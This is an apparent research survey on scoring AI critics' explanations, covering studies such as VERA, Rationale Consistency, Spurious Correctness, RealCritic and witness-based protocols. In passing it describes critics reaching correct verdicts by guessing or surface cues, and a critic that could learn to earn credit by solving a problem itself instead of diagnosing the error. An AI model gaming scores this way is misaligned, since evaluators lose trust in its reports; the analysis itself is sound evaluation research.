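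To make such errors easier to find, Hu and colleagues have the critic fill in a four-stage record. The critic first lists the relevant variables and memory operations. It then traces when each piece of memory is reserved, released and used. Next it states whether this sequence breaks the rule for each type of flaw, and finally it gives a verdict. In the example, the critic would have to write down that the earlier step releases the entry, and a program can search the code for that release and find none.

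Their system, VERA, runs eight checks on each record. Six rely mainly on ordinary programs, and two use a language model to look for unsupported assumptions and for mistakes about variables that refer to the same memory. To test the checks, Hu and colleagues planted errors in existing records in 13 ways, such as deleting a step, reversing the verdict or citing a path through the code that the record had never defined. VERA caught every planted error involving undefined paths, wrong changes of state or contradictory verdicts, but only 53–68% of those in the list of variables and operations. For the two checks that use a language model, the share caught ranged from 17% to 100%, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

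Perfect results on some planted errors are less impressive than they sound, because a program that checks for undefined paths will naturally find one that another program inserted. Hu and colleagues respond that the planted errors resemble those in real records. They asked three language models to list any errors in 3,000 unaltered records, and nearly all the answers fitted the researchers' categories.

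They then applied the checks to records from six models, and found almost the same error rates whether the verdict was right or wrong:

| Check | Records with an error, right verdict (%) | Records with an error, wrong verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations listed correctly | 51 | 48 |
| Paths defined | 23 | 22 |
| No reliance on code that never runs | 0 | 0 |
| No steps missing from the trace | 31 | 31 |
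| Changes of state correct | 39 | 39 |
| Verdict agrees with the rest of the record | 64 | 59 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict does not guarantee correct reasoning. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that half or more of the correct verdicts had a wrong explanation in the sense used by Lu and colleagues. A critic can leave a harmless variable off its list and still identify the real flaw. A record about the wrong flaw can also count as error-free, because VERA never compares the record with the documented cause. The correct verdicts also include acceptances of safe code, which have no flaw to explain.

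The checks may also be too strict to separate good explanations from bad ones. Judging by the study's comparison with another method, VERA found at least one error in about nine out of ten records. It flagged contradictory verdicts in 50–69% of records, depending on the critic. GPT-4.1 caught at least 86% of the contradictions the researchers had planted, but when it listed errors freely in the 3,000 unaltered records, it reported only 152. The instructions for the two tasks differed, but many of the contradictions VERA reports are probably less clear-cut than the planted ones.

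The equal error rates also have a simpler explanation. In the audit of 64 pairs, the models' verdicts were only 46–60% accurate. At accuracy this close to chance, many correct verdicts come from the same guessing as the wrong ones, so the records for both should contain similar errors. This explanation fits the finding that in 32.3% of 777 pairs, the records for the vulnerable and patched versions had exactly the same errors, perhaps because the critic barely distinguished the two versions.

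Guessing is most obvious for one type of flaw, in which a program never releases a resource such as an open file. The release may happen in code that the critic cannot see, so the critic often cannot tell whether the flaw is present. The six models rejected 75% of the functions with this flaw, their highest rate for any type, but they also rejected 73% of the safe ones. The guessing formula gives *d* = (0.75 − 0.73) / 0.27, so the models found about 7% of these flaws.

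## Scoring the reasons of models that compare two responses

Many requests have no single correct response. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), someone tells a chatbot that their presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One response sympathises and offers advice in a bulleted list. The other explains that anxiety about public speaking involves the amygdala, and tells the person to practise more. A critic picks the first response because bullet points are easy to scan. The reference explanation for the same choice is that the response comforts someone who is upset.

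A critic of this kind is called a generative reward model when developers use its preferences to train another model. The trained model learns to write what the critic prefers, so a critic that rewards bullet points may teach it to use them rather than express sympathy.

Scoring a critic's reasons for preferring one response differs in three ways from scoring its explanations of flaws. People can reasonably disagree about which response is better, so the label is less certain than it is for a proof. Every verdict also needs a reason, whereas a critic that accepts a sound program has no flaw to explain. Finally, several reasons can be valid at once, so a critic can give a true reason that is not the main one. For example, it might correctly say that a response's bulleted list is easier to scan when the response is better mainly for another reason, just as a critic might reject a broken proof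 because of a mistyped symbol.

### What guessing predicts

A coin toss picks the better response half the time. Suppose a critic sees the real difference between the responses in some comparisons and tosses a coin in the rest. Its guesses are right as often as they are wrong, so it has as many lucky verdicts as wrong ones. If its accuracy is *A*, the lucky share of its correct verdicts is

(1 − *A*) / *A*.

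If a model either knows which of two responses is better or guesses at random, about half its guesses will be right. At 75% accuracy, it gets 25 verdicts in 100 wrong and about another 25 right by luck, so about a third of its 75 correct verdicts are lucky guesses. At 90% accuracy, the share is about a ninth.

This estimate treats every wrong verdict as an unlucky guess. But a critic can also be wrong because it notices the same strengths and weaknesses as the person who chose the label and weighs them differently. Those wrong verdicts aren't matched by lucky correct ones, so the estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if the critic relies on a surface cue, such as length or layout, that picks the better response more than half the time.

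### Matching a human's reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Rationale Consistency, the share of a human's reasons that a critic also gives. The researchers, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a data set in which experts explain their preferences. The comparisons cover general conversation, programming, science and technical subjects, and languages other than English.

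GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points. It kept only specific problems with a response, and dropped praise, vague remarks and statements that contradicted each other. The researchers used only comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.37 per comparison.

The critic lists its reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict, and only the top five count. A second model then scores how well each human point matches one of the critic's reasons, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. A general remark, such as that one response is better, earns nothing. Each of the critic's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit several times. If *S* is the highest total that any such pairing gives, and *n* is the number of human points, then

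Rationale Consistency = average of *S* / *n* over all comparisons.

One comparison concerns a request for advertisements for a product called Tips. The ads should tell people to play their game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The human preferred response B and listed four problems:

- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
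- Response A goes over 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also preferred response B, so a score based only on verdicts would rate them equally. Among other reasons, o3-mini praised B for announcing that its ads were under 100 characters, for using emoji and for labelling each version. It didn't check the length of the ads, and it matched none of the human's four points. The larger o3 mentioned the length, the missing name and the missing idea of playing in advance, matching three of the four.

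The example also shows that points listed separately can overlap. Three of response A's four slogans go over 100 characters, but all four would fit without their hashtags. The complaints about hashtags and length therefore have largely the same cause, but a critic has to make both to earn full credit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best reached a Rationale Consistency of about 0.4. The human made an average of 4.37 points per comparison, so the best model matched fewer than two of them on average. Rationale Consistency also distinguished models with similar accuracy. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 across the benchmark, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but scored well below it on Rationale Consistency.

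A score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the explanations were wrong, because a critic that names the one decisive problem but misses three minor ones scores only 0.25. The average also includes comparisons in which the critic preferred the wrong response, so it doesn't measure how often a correct verdict has a wrong explanation. The lists can pool comments from three annotators, so any one annotator would probably score below 1 too. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell how much a critic that scores 0.4 could improve.

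Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct preference with a wrong reason "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually describes a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals. Nothing in the advertisement example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything, and its reasons look more like the result of a superficial reading.

### The share of correct preferences with a wrong explanation

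Lai and colleagues measure the mismatch more directly. Their Spurious Correctness is the share of a critic's correct preferences whose explanation fails to match a reference explanation. The joint score, which they call the Fidelity Score, follows from it:

joint score = accuracy × (1 − Spurious Correctness).

Gemini-3-Pro judges whether a critic's explanation matches the reference explanation. It first identifies the decisive factors in the reference, then checks whether the critic explicitly names them. An explanation fails, with no partial credit, if it misses those factors, is vague or invents a reason.

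These are the results for four models on HelpSteer3, in percentages. The last column, which Lai and colleagues do not report, is the share that the coin-toss formula predicts from each model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Spurious Correctness | Joint score | Predicted by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | 34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 35 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 | 32 |
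| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 | 28 |

The accuracies differ by at most 4 points, but the joint scores differ by as much as 43. RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to compare responses, is slightly more accurate than the general-purpose Qwen3-14B but gives the wrong explanation much more often. Lai and colleagues began looking at explanations because these two critics had nearly equal accuracy but very different effects on the models they helped to train.

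Guessing doesn't explain the differences between the models, because it would produce a share of about 30% for all four. RRM-32B's share is far higher, so it may often rely on cues such as formatting that happen to favour the better response. The shares for GPT-5-thinking and Gemini-3-Pro are far below 30%, so many of their wrong verdicts were probably disagreements with the human label rather than guesses.

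The share also depends on the benchmark. RRM-32B's Spurious Correctness was 36.7% on RewardBench2, where all the models were more accurate, and 62.4% on PPE-Preference, where its accuracy was only 65.1%.

Lai and colleagues conclude that models give better explanations when they reason at length before answering, but their results vary by model. On HelpSteer3, Spurious Correctness was 20.5% for the chat version of GPT-5 and 11.7% for the thinking version, and it fell from 44.8% to 34.9% with extended reasoning for the small Qwen3-4B. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 24.9% without extended reasoning to 29.5% with it, and it also rose on the other two benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose on all three, so a comparison of verdicts alone would not have shown that its explanations got worse.

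### The three roles of Gemini-3-Pro

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, graded the matches and had the lowest Spurious Correctness on all three benchmarks. It may be the best judge of responses. But its reasons may also match the references more often because it wrote them, and its grading may favour its own phrasing.

The references for HelpSteer3 have some human basis, because Gemini-3-Pro had to merge three annotators' comments into one explanation and treat their findings as true. RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference supplied only a label, so Gemini-3-Pro had to work out why the preferred response was better. If it found no important difference, it was told to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or formatting, so a critic that praised the bullet points could match the reference. Gemini-3-Pro's explanation may be a good one, but it is not necessarily the reason the human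 had.

The results on PPE-Preference add to the doubt. Gemini-3-Pro agreed with the human label in only 62.7% of comparisons, less often than every other model in the main comparison except Qwen3-8B and the two versions of Qwen3-4B. Yet just 1.6% of its correct preferences had an explanation that did not match. One would expect this if the model gives much the same reasons for a preference whether it chooses the response itself or has to defend someone else's choice.

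Self-preference can't explain all of the results, because models from other companies also did well. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5-thinking had a Spurious Correctness of 11.7% and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 12.5%. The large gap between these models and RRM-32B is therefore more trustworthy than Gemini-3-Pro's lead over them.

Lai and colleagues checked Gemini-3-Pro's grades against human judgments. They took 53 HelpSteer3 comparisons in which Qwen3-14B had preferred the right response, and had people decide whether its explanation matched the reference. Gemini-3-Pro's grades had an F1 of 0.90 against these decisions, which supports using it to grade Qwen3-14B. The check didn't test whether Gemini-3-Pro favours its own explanations, since the sample contained none, or whether the references are right.

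### Why mathematics looks different

An earlier study, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), compared how often models are right for bad reasons when they solve problems and when they judge responses. It reported that correct answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500 very rarely came with invalid reasoning, while a large share of correct preferences on HelpSteer3 came with a flawed explanation.

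In one example, two responses explain what caused the French Revolution. Response B contains historical errors, so the human prefers response A. The critic also prefers A, but says that both responses are factually correct and that A is better structured. Unlike the praise for bullet points, this explanation contains a false statement, and anyone who relied on it would think response B was accurate.

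Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has so many that a solver is unlikely to reach the right one by invalid reasoning, but a comparison has only two, so a critic can easily guess the right one. The coin-toss formula gives a way to test this explanation. The table uses the accuracies they report for the same models on HelpSteer3, and all figures are percentages.

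| Model | Accuracy | Correct preferences with a flawed explanation | Predicted by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 | 26.1 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4 | 33.6 | 24 |
| RM-R1, 7-billion-parameter version | 65.0 | 44.2 | 54 |

On these figures, guessing could account for most of the mismatch, and the least accurate model has the most, as the explanation implies. (The researchers summarise the mismatch as 20–30%, although two of these three figures are higher.)

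The results from *R-Align* fit the prediction from guessing less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Spurious Correctness of 12.4% on HelpSteer3, less than half of both the 26.1% in the table and the 28% that guessing would predict. The two studies used different references and different rules for a match. If the choice of rules can halve the rate, the close fit in the table may be partly a coincidence.

Every critic chooses between two verdicts for every pair of responses, but Spurious Correctness on HelpSteer3 ranges from 5.6% to 59.0% across critics. Having only two options makes guessing easy, but models evidently differ in how often they guess or rely on cues.

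Zheng and colleagues found that few correct answers to grade-school math problems were reached through wrong steps, but about half of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems were. Neither kind of problem offers a short list of answers to choose from, so difficulty must matter too. MATH-500 may show little mismatch partly because current models find its problems easy.

The test is also stricter for preferences than for mathematics. For the mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a correct one and assessed whether the reasoning was valid. For the preferences, it measured how similar the critic's explanation was to the human's. A critic can therefore fail by giving a valid reason that the human didn't give, even though a solver can pass with a valid proof that differs from the correct solution provided. This difference may explain some of the contrast between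 the tasks.

A fairer test would keep the material and the grading rule the same and change only the number of options. RewardBench2 would suit this because each prompt has one preferred response and three rejected ones. Lai and colleagues split these into pairs, but a critic could instead choose among all four, which would lower its chance of guessing correctly from a half to a quarter. If the number of options is the main cause, the share of flawed explanations should fall.

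### Good reasons that are missing from the list

All of these measures can mark a good reason as wrong because the reference doesn't mention it. People rarely write down everything they notice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, counted the separate points in critiques of 100 flawed answers and found an average of 3.31 in those by humans and 8.10 in those by language models. Some of the extra points are surely padding or mistakes, but the human critiques probably leave out some points worth making.

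Splitting the comments into points can remove good reasons as well. In one HelpSteer3 comparison, the user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. Response A says that the user may be thinking of Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized" by her. One annotator remarked that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped this from the list of points because it wasn't a criticism of either response. When GPT-5 then judged the same pair as a critic, one of its reasons was that response A turned to Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd. This reason earned no credit, although it was sensible, since Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers.

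The list for this comparison also includes a doubtful complaint, that the response doesn't refute the claim about hypnosis. The full response states that Howe's remark was a metaphor and not a claim that he had been hypnotised. A critic that read the response carefully and left out this complaint would lose a third of its score.

How much a missing reason costs depends on the rule. Under Rationale Consistency, an extra good reason does no harm unless it takes up one of the five places, and GPT-5 still matched all three human points in the Thatcher example. The rule that Wang, Wang and colleagues use in training is harsher. They compare only the core arguments of the two critiques, and if the human names a fatal error, that error is the only argument that counts. Suppose a critic names the fatal error and adds two other important reasons. It has found everything on the human's list, so its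 recall is 1, but only one of its three arguments is on the list, so its precision is 1/3. Its F1 is

2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

An explanation has to score above 0.5 to count as right, so this one fails, even if both of the extra reasons are good.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning may support the same preference, but argue that this matters little in practice. The strongest models rarely fail to match the references, which they say suggests that good judges agree about the decisive reasons. This is a fair argument that the choice of reasons isn't arbitrary. If many reasons were equally good, models from three companies would not match the same references nearly 90% of the time. But the references came from a language model, and language models may share habits of judgement that people don't. The best models scored only about 0.4 against lists of points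 taken more directly from human comments. The two results are compatible, because a critic can name the decisive factor and still miss most of a human's list.

Two other findings suggest that the problem is limited. Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated their test on 207 comparisons of creative writing, with a different group of annotators. The models ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Missing reasons may therefore lower the scores without greatly changing which models do best. Wang, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 explanations by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the core arguments in these explanations with the human's, and its results matched the labels in 45 cases, so a good reason missing from the human's comments can have caused at most four errors. However, the sample is small, and the human's comments may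 have influenced the labels.

Sun and colleagues' MetaCritique (2024) addresses part of the problem by checking whether each point in a critique is true. It applies to critiques of a single answer, but the same idea would work for comparisons. GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique, then splits both critiques into points. Precision is the share of the critic's points that are factually correct. GPT-4 judges this from the question, the answer and the reference answer, but not the reference critique, so a true point earns credit even if the reference critique omits it. Recall is the share of the reference critique's points that the critic also makes or implies. The overall score is the F1 of the two. Compared with human labels, GPT-4's decisions about individual points were 85–89% accurate, about as accurate as those of a person doing the same task.

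Recall still depends on the reference, and it favours long critiques. GPT-4's reference critiques contain 7.02 points on average, so a human who makes 3.31 points would have a recall of only about 47%, even if every point were true, important and matched one of GPT-4's. Rewarding recall alone encourages padding, and a critic that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained this way learned to write far too many criticisms. Precision favours short critiques, because a critic can keep it high by making a single safe remark.

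Neither number measures whether a point is important. In the advertisement example, o3-mini's remark that response B labels each of its options is true, so it would raise precision. The model's F1 would still be zero, because it made none of the human's four points. If it had also mentioned the missing product name, precision would have given both remarks the same weight.

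## Testing an explanation by what it makes possible

Comparing an explanation with a reference can penalise a good reason that the reference leaves out. Another way to test an explanation is to act on it and check the result. In the razor problem, the critique about the free pack leads to the right price, but the one about the coupon doesn't. This test needs only the right answer, so nobody has to write a reference explanation.

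### RealCritic

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this idea. The critic receives a problem and a solution and checks the solution step by step. If it finds an error, it describes the cause, stops checking, and writes a corrected solution that keeps the steps before the error. If it finds none, it repeats the solution's answer. The score is the share of items for which the critic's final answer is right.

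In one example, Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn and Shawn takes 24. The task is to find how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. A model's solution gives Dennis and Edward 2.5 lawns each, rounds both down to 2, adds Shawn's 5 and gets 9. When asked to critique this solution, the model objected to the rounding, because two half-mown lawns add up to a whole one when people work together. It then added the three mowing rates, found that the group finishes a lawn every 12 minutes, and got the right answer of 10.

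Tang and colleagues argue that a critique is good if it leads to a better solution, and that a critic can give the right verdict without any useful analysis. To support this, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions to 100 competition problems from Lin and colleagues' CriticBench, and graduate students in science and mathematics assessed the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but about a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) had a poor analysis.

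That third covers more than correct rejections, because it includes critiques that accepted a sound solution after claiming to find an error in it. The students also rated a critique with a wrong verdict as high quality unless its analysis contradicted the verdict, so "high quality" did not always mean that the analysis was right.

The benchmark has 2,093 solutions, about half of them correct. They come from five mathematics datasets and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. Critics assessed solutions by other models and, in a separate test, their own. The table gives average scores in percent and how often each model got the right answer when it solved the problems itself.

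| Model | Solving from scratch | Critiquing its own solutions | Critiquing other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

A critic that accepted everything would score about 50 on other models' solutions. All six models scored higher, and o1-mini, the only reasoning model among them, did best. It was also the only one to improve on its own solutions. The other five changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Tang and colleagues also asked the critics to reconsider over several rounds, and three of the six got steadily worse.

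These models date from 2024. The improvement o1-mini made on its own solutions depends on two of the eight datasets, where it gained 19.4 and 24.0 points. Without them, it would have lost about 3 points on average. On College Math, one of the two, o1-mini solved only 20.1% of the problems from scratch, while every other model solved at least 40%. That low score could partly reflect answers in the wrong format, which a second attempt would fix without finding any error in the reasoning.

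### A right correction after a wrong diagnosis

Suppose another critic rejects the mowing solution because Shawn can't have finished his fifth lawn in time. This is false, since he finishes it after exactly 120 minutes. Anyone who acted on this complaint alone would get 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 lawns. But the critic then writes its own solution by adding the three rates and gets 10. Its wrong explanation earns full credit because the critic can solve the problem without a correct one.

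Tang and colleagues anticipated this shortcut. They had a language model check for critics that solved the problem before critiquing the solution, or that named an error and then worked around it. The second part of this check should catch the critic that blames Shawn. Experts reviewed 100 critiques by hand and found that 98 had followed the required procedure, so the researchers left the check out of the scoring. But a critic can follow the procedure and still misdiagnose the error.

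Four of the six models in the table scored higher when they solved the problems from scratch than when they critiqued other models' solutions, so they would have done better on the benchmark by ignoring the solution they were supposed to assess. Their lower critique scores suggest that they usually didn't take this shortcut, but a critic trained to maximise the critique score could learn to.

The score can also underrate a critic that explains an error correctly and then makes a mistake in a later step. On a separate set of only wrong solutions, Llama-3.1-70B reached the right answer for 85.3% of the grade-school problems but only 18.7% of the olympiad ones. Some of the failures on the harder problems may have followed a correct diagnosis. *MMRefine* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, grades detection and correction separately. In one case, a model's final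 answer was right but its correction had failed, so it received credit only for detecting the error.

Some corrections need no explanation. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), models that had failed a problem in all four attempts could sometimes correct their answer after learning only whether it was right or wrong. A fifth attempt might also have succeeded by chance.

### Separate correctors and runs without a critique

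If a different model writes the correction, the critic can't make up for a bad explanation. *DeepCritic* (2025) passed critiques by a 7-billion-parameter model to the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which revised the solutions the critic had rejected. The larger model's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. With critiques from the untrained version of the same small model, it fell from 77.0% to 76.2%.

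Using a separate corrector doesn't test the explanation if the critique contains the answer. Another critic in the same test raised the accuracy to 83.4%, but it often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error and solved the whole problem. *DeepCritic* therefore lists that critic's results separately, under "answer leakage". Even the 82.0% result doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the large model might have fixed the same solutions if told only that they were wrong.

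A run without a critique shows how much the corrector can do alone. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested thirteen open models as both "students", which solve problems, and "teachers", which comment on failed attempts. A student had up to ten attempts and stopped when it got the right answer. The table shows the students' average gain in accuracy after the first attempt, in percentage points.

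| Task | No feedback | Feedback from itself | Feedback from its best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Rule-learning puzzles (Linguini) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Simply trying again produced between 43% and 56% of the gain that students made with their best teachers. Without this comparison, the whole gain would seem to come from the critiques. The rest of the gain is better evidence that the feedback was useful, but it somewhat overstates the benefit because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results, and on the programming and visual tasks the teachers also saw details of how each attempt had failed. The teachers seem to have rarely leaked answers. They were told not to, and an audit of two tasks found leaks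 in no more than 5% of their messages.

Differences between students (the correctors) accounted for 77–97% of the variation in gains, and differences between teachers (the critics) for only 1–12%. Scores for two critics are therefore comparable only if the same model acts on both sets of critiques. A weak corrector is less likely to reach the right answer despite a false explanation, but it may also fail to use a good one.

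Comparing critics with each other can reduce the apparent benefit further. In *ToolRM* (2025), a small model revised its requests to software tools. Its accuracy was 11.4 points higher with a trained critic's critiques than with no critique, but only 2.0 points higher than with an untrained critic's.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a way to change only the truth of the explanation, which none of these comparisons does. Annotators write critiques of video captions that are good enough to guide a model to the final caption. A language model then damages each critique in one respect, for example by adding a false claim or leaving out some of the errors it identifies. If the model correcting the caption does as well with the damaged critique as with the original, it isn't relying on the explanation. The same test would work for proofs and programs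 if someone has correct critiques to start from.

### Corrections without an answer key

Many tasks have no single right answer to compare a correction with, but some still allow automatic checks of particular behaviours. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic reported that a poll's web page revealed the results too early and that a missing identifier stopped votes from updating. After a model made both repairs, two checks that had failed passed. This is better evidence for an explanation than a correct final answer would be, because each check covers a behaviour the critic complained about.

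Without such checks, someone has to judge whether the revised version is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) scores critiques by which revised responses are preferred, and acknowledges that its estimates of their usefulness are inaccurate. A biased judge makes such estimates less accurate still. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that feedback led models to change content more relative to style, but that the model comparing the responses favoured changes of style. A critique that corrected a fact could therefore score lower than one that improved the formatting.

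### Witnesses

A critic can also supply evidence that the work fails, so nobody has to correct the work. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* requires such evidence for a critique to be valid. It aims to compare models on problems too hard for people to solve or fully check. A person who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step doesn't follow from the step before.

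A critique in this protocol consists of a claim and a witness *w*. The witness might be a counterexample, a violated constraint, a failing test or an internal contradiction. A verifier examines it against the question *q* and the answer *a* within a budget *B*, which limits the effort it can spend. It returns one of three results: upheld, rejected or unresolved. The critique is valid if

Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) = upheld.

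The verifier must never accept an invalid witness, so that any claim of error it accepts proves the answer wrong. If it accepts no such claim, the answer may still be wrong in a way that the critics who examined it failed to prove.

The rules explicitly cover critiques that reach the right verdict with the wrong explanation. If a critic calls a proof circular when the real problem is a missing case, the judges record that the answer has a flaw but not the one the critic named, and they reject the critique. The rules are more lenient when a critique mixes true and false complaints, since one real error is enough for the judges to uphold it.

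The researchers tried the protocol with eight models and questions from 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote questions, answered those of the others and critiqued their answers. The critic and answerer could debate a complaint before the other models judged it. When those judges disagreed, people with a master's degree or doctorate decided. Critics rejected 618 answers, and the published totals imply that 593 of these rejections, or 96%, stood. People had to decide only 44 of them.

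This is far better than the results in *When Verification Fails*, where only about a quarter of correct rejections identified the actual error. But the errors in this test were probably much easier to identify. According to GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the truth, the four strongest models answered 97–99% of questions correctly and the other four only 16–45%, so most wrong answers came from weak models such as GPT-3.5. The critics also had up to five rounds to check and revise their critiques.

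The researchers also report that GPT-5.4 agreed with 88–96% of each model's critiques, and conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. But this figure measures agreement only on verdicts, so it can't show that GPT-3.5 found the real errors.

GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged 160 (4.2%) incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The share was 14.5–18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs by the four strongest models. This comparison misses cases in which both answers make the same mistake.

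### Flaws with and without a witness

A witness is easiest to provide when a single case can refute the work's claim. One counterexample disproves a general statement, and one input can show that a program fails. For the program that replaces characters with longer codes, a text full of ampersands is a witness.

Even a perfect witness may not support the explanation that comes with it. A critic could supply the text full of ampersands but claim that the program fails because it never checks the length of its input. Running the program would confirm the verdict but not the stated cause. To test the cause, a programmer could add the length check and run the same text again. The program would still fail, showing that the explanation was wrong.

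A gap in an argument is harder to demonstrate. The circle proof never shows that a shortest curve exists, but its conclusion is true and so has no counterexample. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* covers such cases with claims of "obscurity", in which the witness points to the missing or unexplained step. The verifier then has to judge whether the step needed a justification, which critics often get wrong. Sometimes a critic can do better by showing that the same reasoning leads to a plainly false conclusion elsewhere. For example, reasoning of the same form as the circle proof would show that 1 is the largest whole number.

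Gaps are too common to ignore, since unjustified leaps were the errors GPT-5.5 missed most often in VerifierBench. Claims that something exists can also be hard to refute if the answer doesn't construct an example. A critic may have to rule out every possible example, and no short excerpt from the answer would prove that none exists.

A criticism of poor judgement gives readers even less to check. If someone has frozen in front of an audience and a response lectures them about the amygdala, a critic can quote the lecture, and anyone can confirm that the quotation is accurate. But whether the person needed sympathy more than an explanation is still a matter of opinion.

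## How reliable the graders of explanations are

Few critiques include a witness that a program can run, so most scores for explanations depend on a grader, usually another language model. Graders either match or judge. In matching, an expert has already recorded the real flaw, and the grader decides whether the critic names the same one. For the razor problem, it only has to look for the free pack in the critique. In judging, the grader has no such record, so it has to work out why the solution fails before it can tell a good explanation (the free pack) from a bad one (the coupon).

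A grader's success at matching explanations to an expert's record is not evidence that it can judge them without the record. On VerifierBench, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time when it had the expert's record, a task that Kong and colleagues call relatively straightforward. As a critic without the record, it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs. That figure doesn't measure how well it would judge explanations without the record either, because checking a flaw that someone else has pointed out is easier than finding one.

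### Matching an explanation to a reference

Researchers have checked several matching graders in quite different ways. The most detailed check is in *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a version of the vulnerability study described earlier.

| Grader | Material | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Critiques of proofs | Human experts | 96.7% agreement |
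| GPT-5 | Explanations of security flaws | Researchers' coding of 400 outputs | Wrong in 9% of "mismatch" and 1.5% of "match" decisions |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Causes of errors in grade-school mathematics | Experts' labels for 1,668 explanations | Overall scores close to those from manual grading |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Reasons for preferring a response | People's decisions on 53 explanations | F1 of 0.90 |
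| Two models | Reasons matched to a human's list | Each other | R-squared of 0.983 |

An overall agreement rate like the first one can hide errors in the cases that matter most, where the grader has to compare explanations. These are the critiques that correctly reject a flawed proof, about 27% of those on VerifierBench. In all other cases, the verdict alone determines the score. If the experts checked a sample with the same mix, and every disagreement was about a correct rejection, the grader would have misgraded about 12% of those. A correct rejection earns between 0.5 and 1 point, so errors at that rate could change the average score on flawed proofs by at most about 3.5 points, which is too little to overturn the main result, a drop of 12.3 points.

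The check of GPT-4-Turbo used 1,668 cases from MR-GSM8K in which a critic had rejected a flawed solution and named the right step. Zeng and colleagues call GPT-4 a "decent" grader because its MR-Scores were close to those from manual grading. Similar scores are weak evidence that the individual decisions were right, because the cause of the error accounts for only half of the MR-Score and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A grader that wrongly passed 15 of every 100 explanations and wrongly failed another 15 would produce the same score as a perfect one.

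Lai and colleagues measured Gemini-3-Pro's F1 of 0.90 on explanations by Qwen3-14B. About 40% of that model's explanations fail to match the reference, so an F1 of 0.90 implies roughly four to seven wrong decisions out of 53, or 8–13%. That error rate is small compared with the gap between RRM-32B and GPT-5-thinking, but larger than Gemini-3-Pro's own Spurious Correctness of 5.6%.

### When two graders agree

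The last figure in the table comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues, who compared two graders for Rationale Consistency. R-squared measures how closely one set of scores follows a straight line when plotted against another. The high value means that the choice between these two graders makes little difference to how critics compare, but it doesn't mean that the scores are right. If one grader always gave half the score of the other, R-squared would be 1, even though at most one could be accurate.

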